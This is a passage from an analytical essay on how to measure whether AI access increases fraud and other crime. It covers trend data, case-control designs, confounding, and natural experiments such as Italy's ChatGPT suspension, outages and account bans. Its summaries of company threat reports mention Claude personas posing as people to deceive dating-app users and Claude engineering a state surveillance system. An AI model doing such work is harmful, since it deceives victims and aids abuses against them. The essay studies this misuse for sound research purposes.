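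Even within one state, the people who use AI may not be the people who lose money. Microsoft's index covers people only up to age 64, while people aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of the losses in 2025, or 37 percent. The comparison of ten states mainly measures how much potential victims use AI. Their use could also affect crime, but not in the way the researcher set out to test. For instance, they might ask a chatbot whether a message is a scam, or how to report one.

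### Comparing years

Comparing one country across years avoids differences between places, but AI use has risen along with nearly everything else people do online. The FBI's figures for total losses start well before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022.

| Year | Losses ($ billion) | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2 | |
| 2021 | 6.9 | 2.7 (64%) |
| 2022 | 10.3 | 3.4 (49%) |
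| 2023 | 12.5 | 2.2 (21%) |
| 2024 | 16.6 | 4.1 (33%) |
| 2025 | 20.9 | 4.3 (26%) |

These losses have a correlation of 0.99 with the calendar year, so anything that rose steadily over the period would match them about as well as AI use does. The apparent effect of AI also depends on how a researcher extends the earlier trend. From 2020 to 2022, losses rose by an average of $3.05 billion a year. At that pace they would have reached about $19.5 billion in 2025, so AI might seem to have added $1.4 billion. But the same increase was also growth of about 57 percent a year, and at that rate losses would have reached nearly $40 billion, so AI would seem to have prevented about $19 billion.

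The way harm is recorded can also change between years. From 2023 to 2025, phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064, while the total for all ages fell from 298,878 to 191,561. The 17-fold rise among older people probably reflects a change in how the FBI collected or classified complaints.

The number of reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC began combining reports about the same viral material, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug. The total rose by about 4 percent in 2025, but it would have fallen slightly without Amazon's 1.1 million reports about training data.

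The rarest harms happen too seldom for these comparisons to be useful. If no country has suffered a mass-casualty attack carried out with AI's help, every country's count is zero, however much its people use AI. After four years without an attack, we could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a worldwide rate above about 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. After a first attack, one country would have a count of one and the rest would still have zero, but we could learn almost nothing about the cause from that country's level of AI use.

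### What sudden changes can reveal

These records are more useful for noticing when one kind of harm changes much faster than similar kinds. Complaints about criminals posing as government officials rose by 87 percent in 2025, from 17,367 to 32,424. Complaints about business email fraud rose by 16 percent, and phishing complaints fell by 1 percent. A general increase in internet use or in people's willingness to report would probably have affected all three.

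More reporting could explain part of the rise, because the FBI warned the public in May 2025 about criminals impersonating senior officials. But the average loss rose from about $23,400 to $24,600, and it would have fallen if the warning had mainly prompted people to report minor attempts. Fraud itself probably increased too. Cloned voices are one possible cause, although only 260 of the 32,424 complaints mentioned AI. Monthly figures would show whether the rise began before the warning and whether it followed the release of a particular AI tool.

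A very large jump from almost nothing can show that a new kind of harm has appeared. HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge* says that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, recorded a 26,385 percent increase in AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in one year. A rise from 13 videos to 3,443, about 265 times as many, would produce that percentage. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it. An analyst should report the two counts instead of the percentage, along with the total number of abuse videos, since offenders may have switched from other abuse videos to AI-made ones.

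Other sudden changes in the counts have nothing to do with offenders. NCMEC received 158 percent more reports of adults enticing children online in 2025, and 323 percent more reports of child sex trafficking, after a new law required companies to report both. THE Journal reports that one automated system from the company Palo Alto Networks confirmed 14,090 software flaws in two months, nearly all of them previously unreported. Treating newly reported flaws as a measure of harm would suggest that security had sharply worsened, even though defenders were finding flaws they could then repair.

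A careful analyst could report that, among the ten states, internet crime complaints were 29 percent more common where more people used AI, and that those states also had younger and more urban populations. The analyst would also give total complaints alongside the AI-related ones, explain who labeled them AI-related, and state that the locations are the victims'. The analyst would not convert the 29 percent into a risk ratio for AI access, because the data don't show how much AI the offenders used or where they were.

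## Comparing offenders with controls, and using changes in access

State totals can't show whether the people who commit fraud are the people who use AI. A case-control study could, because it starts with individual offenders and determines whether each of them used AI.

### Designing a case-control study of fraud

A researcher studying AI and fraud should choose one kind of fraud and include everyone who committed it, with or without AI. If she includes only AI-assisted frauds, all of her cases will be AI users, just as everyone who dies by gun suicide had access to a gun. For example, her cases could be adults living in one country and convicted there of online investment fraud, for a first known offence that began within a chosen two-year period. Restricting the cases to frauds carried out entirely by text message, where AI is especially useful, would repeat Kellermann's mistake of counting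 only suicides at home.

Death records include almost every suicide, but courts convict only some fraudsters. If AI use changes the chance of conviction, the odds ratio changes in the same proportion. Suppose AI has no effect on who commits fraud, but offenders who use it are half as likely to be convicted. The study would find an odds ratio of 0.5, and AI would appear to prevent fraud. The study would also miss gangs abroad, so its result would apply only to offenders within the country.

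The controls should be people who would have become cases if they had committed the fraud. One control group could be a random sample of adult internet users in the same country, matched to the offenders by age and sex. A second could be people convicted of a crime for which AI is little help, such as burglary. Burglars have also been willing to break the law, so comparing fraudsters with them reduces confounding by criminal intent. But burglars may be less comfortable with computers than fraudsters, which would make the odds ratio too high. If the two control groups gave very different results, the researcher would know that her answer depends on the choice of controls.

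Only AI use before the offence counts as exposure. The researcher needs the date of each offender's first step towards the fraud, such as registering a fake website, and she gives the matched control the same date. She should separately analyse use that began at least six months before that date. Someone who subscribed to a chatbot the week before may have done so to commit the fraud, much as some people buy a gun because they already plan to kill themselves.

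She also needs equally good evidence about both groups. Police can search an offender's phone, while a control may only fill in a questionnaire. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each group used AI, but phone searches identify 38 of the 40 offenders who did, and only 32 of the 40 controls admit to it. The odds ratio is then (38 ÷ 62) ÷ (32 ÷ 68), or 1.3, although AI use is equally common in both groups. To avoid this, she could ask everyone for permission to get their account history from the AI companies, and have someone who doesn't know which people are offenders classify it.

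Besides AI use, she should record every other source of help each person had, along with their previous convictions, debts, occupation and computer skills. She should note whether an offender worked in a group, because someone who never used a chatbot may have worked with someone who did. She should also record the number of victims and the amount stolen, since an odds ratio gives a fraudster with one victim the same weight as a fraudster with 500.

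If 40 percent of controls used AI and the true odds ratio is 1.5, the study needs about 390 offenders and 390 controls for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. If 95 percent of controls used AI, it needs about 2,400 of each. Where nearly everyone used AI, it makes more sense to compare how much people used it or which models they had.

### Why threat reports can't supply the cases

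AI companies publish detailed accounts of the offenders they catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, where about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude posing as a person. In two weeks, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

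A researcher can't use these offenders as cases, because a company sees only people who use its AI. The number of offenders without AI is therefore zero, and the odds ratio is infinite whether AI caused all of the fraud or none of it. Adding well-chosen controls doesn't help, because the odds ratio is still infinite if 40 percent or 90 percent of them use AI.

The reports don't describe a typical sample of users who commit crimes, either. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity and had enough detail on to assess thoroughly. Anthropic rated 33 percent of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 percent in the next six. Attackers may have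 become more dangerous, as Anthropic believes. But the share would also rise if the company got better at recognising elaborate attacks, or if unskilled attackers moved to other models.

An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. Anthropic found a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and it banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units. The amount of harm is uncertain too, because OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and couldn't verify their claims about how much they earned.

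Threat reports occasionally show what someone does after a refusal. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. We can't estimate from such cases how many people carry on by other means after a refusal, because those who give up leave nothing to report.

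Posts on criminal forums give a different picture, because researchers can collect them without first selecting people who use AI. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched about 373,000 posts and comments from nine fraud communities on the darknet forum Dread. Only 0.3 percent mentioned AI, and 62 percent of those mentions came from the hacking community. The community on bank fraud had three mentions, and the one on money laundering had five. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) also found much scepticism about AI among cybercriminals, and its researchers knew of no earlier systematic study of AI adoption across such a community.

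The 0.3 percent figure doesn't measure the share of fraudsters who use AI, because people rarely name their tools in every post, and someone who uses a chatbot routinely may never mention it. But it is a useful corrective to reports that cover only offenders who use AI.

### When criminal intent explains the whole result

Even a study with well-chosen cases and controls could find a strong association when AI access has no effect. Suppose that 3 percent of AI subscribers already intend to commit crimes, compared with 1 percent of everyone else. Suppose also that this intent makes a person 100 times as likely to commit fraud in a given year, and that AI access makes no difference.

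| | Subscribers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People with criminal intent | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Offenders among them (100 per 100,000) | 30 | 10 |
| Offenders among the rest (1 per 100,000) | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| All offenders | 39.7 | 19.9 |

Subscribers commit fraud at 2.0 times the rate of other people (39.7 ÷ 19.9), and a case-control study would find that ratio. It would find the same ratio if AI doubled the risk and intent were equally common among subscribers and other people.

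The ratio depends heavily on the share of subscribers with criminal intent, which nobody knows. If that share were 2 percent instead of 3 percent, the ratio would be 1.5, and if it were 5 percent, the ratio would be 3.0. A survey is unlikely to measure this share accurately, because people planning fraud have good reason to hide their intent.

Adjusting for criminal records removes only part of the bias. If half of the people with criminal intent had a conviction and nobody else did, then among people without a conviction, subscribers would still commit fraud at about 1.7 times the rate of non-subscribers.

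Miller's team argued persuasively that no known trait was both common enough among gun owners and dangerous enough to explain the association between gun ownership and suicide. With AI, criminal intent could plausibly meet both conditions, since people who plan to commit fraud have a reason to subscribe and are far more likely than others to commit it. The E-value for a ratio of 2.0 is 3.4, but this doesn't help much here, because a factor as strongly tied to fraud as intent can produce that ratio while being only three times as common among subscribers as among non-subscribers.

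The timing of offences is also less informative than the timing of suicides, because an intention to commit a crime often lasts much longer than an intention to die.

Gun researchers reduced the effect of buyers' intentions on their results by studying people who lived with someone else's gun. Similarly, researchers studying AI can look for cases in which a government, a company or a technical fault changed people's access.

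### The release of ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 changed access to AI for more people than any later ban. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) compared reports of cybercrime before and after the release. It used an interrupted time series, which fits separate trends before and after an event and tests whether the level or slope changes.

The first dataset had 464 million reports of internet addresses involved in malicious activity, from January 2022 to October 2023. At the release, weekly reports jumped by 1.12 million (uncertainty range 625,000 to 1.61 million), to about 24 percent above the level the earlier trend had reached. In a second dataset, on cryptocurrency scams, weekly reports jumped by 722 (uncertainty range 416 to 1,028) from an earlier trend level of about 950.

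These are large changes, but the study had no comparison group, so anything else that happened around the same time could explain them. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed less than three weeks earlier, leaving many customers desperate to recover money. Luu and Samuel adjusted for the price of Bitcoin, but that wouldn't account for scams aimed at those customers. They note that a control series would strengthen this kind of analysis.

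If criminals took time to adopt ChatGPT, we also wouldn't expect an immediate jump. On Dread, members of the community about defrauding banks first mentioned AI 18 months after the release. The jump in malicious addresses could instead have happened because more organisations had started to report automatically. A researcher could test this by repeating the analysis with false release dates, or with a kind of attack that ChatGPT couldn't help with at the time. If those analyses also showed jumps, the release would probably not be the cause.

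### Italy's suspension

Italy's data protection authority ruled against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI blocked users in the country until late April. A researcher could compare fraud by offenders in Italy with fraud by offenders in France and Spain before, during and after the block. If ChatGPT had been increasing fraud, fraud in Italy should have fallen relative to the other two countries during the block and risen again once access returned.

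Frauds that foreign gangs commit against Italians would be a good negative control, because those gangs kept their access. If these frauds also fell, that would suggest a change in reporting, or in how careful Italians were, rather than an effect on offenders.

Several published studies have used the suspension, but they examined lawful work and businesses. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 software developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used the code-sharing site GitHub. For two working days after the block, less experienced Italian developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on a given day. More experienced developers did slightly less routine work but otherwise changed little. Novices may have been losing more time to ChatGPT's errors than they saved with its help, and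 the same could have been true of inexperienced criminals in 2023.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of the same research, reported a large but brief fall in output. The results changed this much between versions even though GitHub records developers' work automatically. Researchers studying crime, who have much poorer records, should therefore choose their outcomes and comparison countries before looking at the data.

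*Beyond Code* (2025) used France and Portugal for comparison and also followed developers after the block ended. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared firms within Italy and found that during the suspension, the shares of firms more exposed to the technology did about 9 percent worse than those of less exposed firms. Share prices reflect investors' expectations as well as any actual loss of output. A crime researcher could make a similar comparison between frauds that require fluent writing in a foreign language and frauds that don't.

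The suspension was a weak test of access. Kreitmeir and Raschky found signs that Italians quickly turned to virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and GitHub's AI assistant remained available. The suspension also lasted only four weeks. Suppose 5 percent of fraudsters in Italy used ChatGPT and half of them stopped committing fraud during the suspension, so fraud fell by 2.5 percent. The police would have to record about 14,400 frauds in those four weeks for the fall to be three times the typical chance variation.

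Potential victims lost access too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. If people were already commonly using it this way in 2023, the suspension may have made some Italians easier to deceive, and fraud losses could have risen even if offenders became less productive. Total losses would still be the right measure for judging a national ban, but they wouldn't show how access affects offenders.

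### Outages

A technical failure takes a system away from everyone at once, usually without warning, and researchers have used such failures to study share trading. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined ChatGPT outages. According to SMU, the Singapore university where the team worked, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 percent lower than average during eight major outages in 2023. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a similar fall of 5.6 percent in trading by small investors.

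The checks in He's trading study would also suit a study of fraud. The trading study compared the same five-minute intervals of the trading day and excluded days with company news or major economic announcements. A placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, found none. A fraud researcher could count phishing emails or scam messages on dating apps during an outage and at the same hour in other weeks. As negative controls, she could look for a change at invented outage times and in messages from gangs that rely on another company's model.

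The dating-app studio would have been a suitable subject. Its Claude personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 7,000 an hour, so a two-hour outage would have stopped about 14,000 messages if the studio had no replacement ready. Losses might not fall, though, because a victim who gets no reply on Tuesday evening may pay on Wednesday. The researcher therefore has to check whether payments rise over the following days to make up the difference. If a fraud takes months, an outage of a few hours may delay payments without preventing any.

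Outages don't happen at random, either. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that problems with Claude clustered around surges in demand and releases of new models. If fraudsters are busiest at the same times as other users, outages will coincide with unusually high fraud, which can hide any drop caused by losing access to AI. If a fault also interrupts email or messaging, fraud would fall even if the fraudsters didn't use AI.

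When one company's system fails, users can turn to another, so researchers can use the outage to estimate only the marginal effect of that system. To get closer to the total effect of AI, they would need several systems to fail together. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) summarises a study that used outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If enough of those outages overlapped, researchers could compare failures of one system with failures of several.

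### Account bans

A company that bans an account knows exactly when access ended. But it bans people because it thinks they are dangerous, so comparing them with everyone else would repeat the problem with the Californians who gave up their handguns. Even if banned users later commit more fraud than others, the bans may have prevented some.

A fairer comparison would use people on either side of a cut-off. Suppose a company scores accounts from 0 to 100 for signs of fraud and bans those that score 80 or more. Users who score 79 and 80 are probably very similar, but only those who score 80 lose access. If the ban works, later fraud should drop suddenly at 80. Economists call this a regression discontinuity. Anthropic has a risk score for attackers with a maximum of 100, but it applied the score to accounts it had already banned, so that data has no comparison group.

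If reviewers have more borderline accounts than they can check in a week, a company could also choose at random which to review first. Some users would then lose access weeks before similar users did, without the company delaying action against anyone it knew to be dangerous. In both designs, fraud before the ban is a good negative control, because the comparison isn't fair if the two groups already differed then.

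A ban may change access less than it appears to. The dating-app studio got new accounts in bulk from resellers in China and used other companies' models for some tasks. Banning a reseller's account, by contrast, cuts off many customers at once, most of whom may have done nothing wrong.

A ban can also come after the AI has helped with the misuse. One user had Claude do most of the engineering for a phone-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the system ran on its own computers with a local AI model, so the ban did not affect it. A study of what happened after that ban would find no effect of access, even though Claude had helped build the system.

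### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive use. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Some defenders therefore had access to models of this class about two months before most attackers did.

Researchers could first use the release to measure defence, by comparing successful attacks on software whose makers had the model with those on similar software whose makers didn't. The organisations that got it in April weren't a random sample, because Anthropic wanted to protect important software. But Anthropic says it later added about 150 more organisations. These are a better comparison group for the first ones than organisations it never chose. Attacks that rely on stolen passwords would be a negative control, since fixing software flaws shouldn't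 prevent them.

The comparison would still miss some of the benefit, because repairs to widely used software also protect the comparison group. Attacks could then decline by the same amount in both groups, and the researcher would find no difference even if the programme had worked well.

Researchers could use the June release to test the effect of attackers' access by comparing attacks that require the new model's abilities with attacks that older models could already support, which would be the negative control. But the public version had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so attackers did not get what defenders had been using. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models up to August. The safeguards may have stopped it, attackers may have stayed with weaker models, or Anthropic may have missed it. In one biological case, the company says its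 safeguards pushed a researcher onto older models. If most attackers also used older models, the June release hardly changed their access, and we would learn little about the effect of full access from a study that found no increase in attacks.

Releasing a system to some places before others would allow a cleaner comparison. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool 11 weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared the countries' trends over those weeks. It counted everyone with access as exposed, whether or not they used the tool, to avoid comparing people who chose to use it with people who didn't. The tool changed the wording of petitions but not how well they did, so a study of fraud should measure losses as well as how persuasive the messages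 are. An AI company could improve on this design by choosing the order of countries at random, if researchers knew where the offenders were.

### The records these studies need

Most of these comparisons depend on information that companies or regulators would have to save before anyone knew which event to study.

| Who keeps it | Record | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | When each account had access, to which model and with which safeguards | Establishing exposure before an offence |
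| AI company | The same details for a random sample of ordinary users | Supplying controls |
| AI company | Links between accounts that belong to one person, and a flag for resellers | Counting people instead of accounts |
| AI company | Risk scores, bans and near misses, with dates and the rule in force | Comparing users on either side of a cut-off |
| AI company | The start, end, cause and region of every outage | Excluding faults that also affected other services |
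| AI company | Who received a restricted model and when, and who applied but did not get it | Finding comparison groups |
| Police, banks and regulators | All frauds, with the dates of first contact, payment and report, and the offender's location if known | Measuring total harm at the right time and place |

Companies are least likely to keep a sample of ordinary users' records, because those records don't help them catch offenders. If a company saves the histories of suspicious accounts for two years but deletes everyone else's after a month, a researcher will find old AI use among offenders and none among controls. She needs equally long histories for both groups.

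Anthropic also argues that providers must keep some data to detect misuse, and reports that state-linked researchers have exploited arrangements under which it keeps none. But keeping more data puts the privacy of millions of innocent users at risk. For most of these studies, the company could keep dates, model versions and amounts of use without keeping conversations. A regulator or statistics agency could match this data to police records and give researchers only anonymous results. The regulator or agency would need data from every large provider, because one company's logs don't cover what people use elsewhere.

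Downloaded open-weight models leave no company records of use. To study them, researchers would have to rely on police searches of offenders' computers and on what controls were willing to say or show, so the evidence for the two groups would again be unequal.
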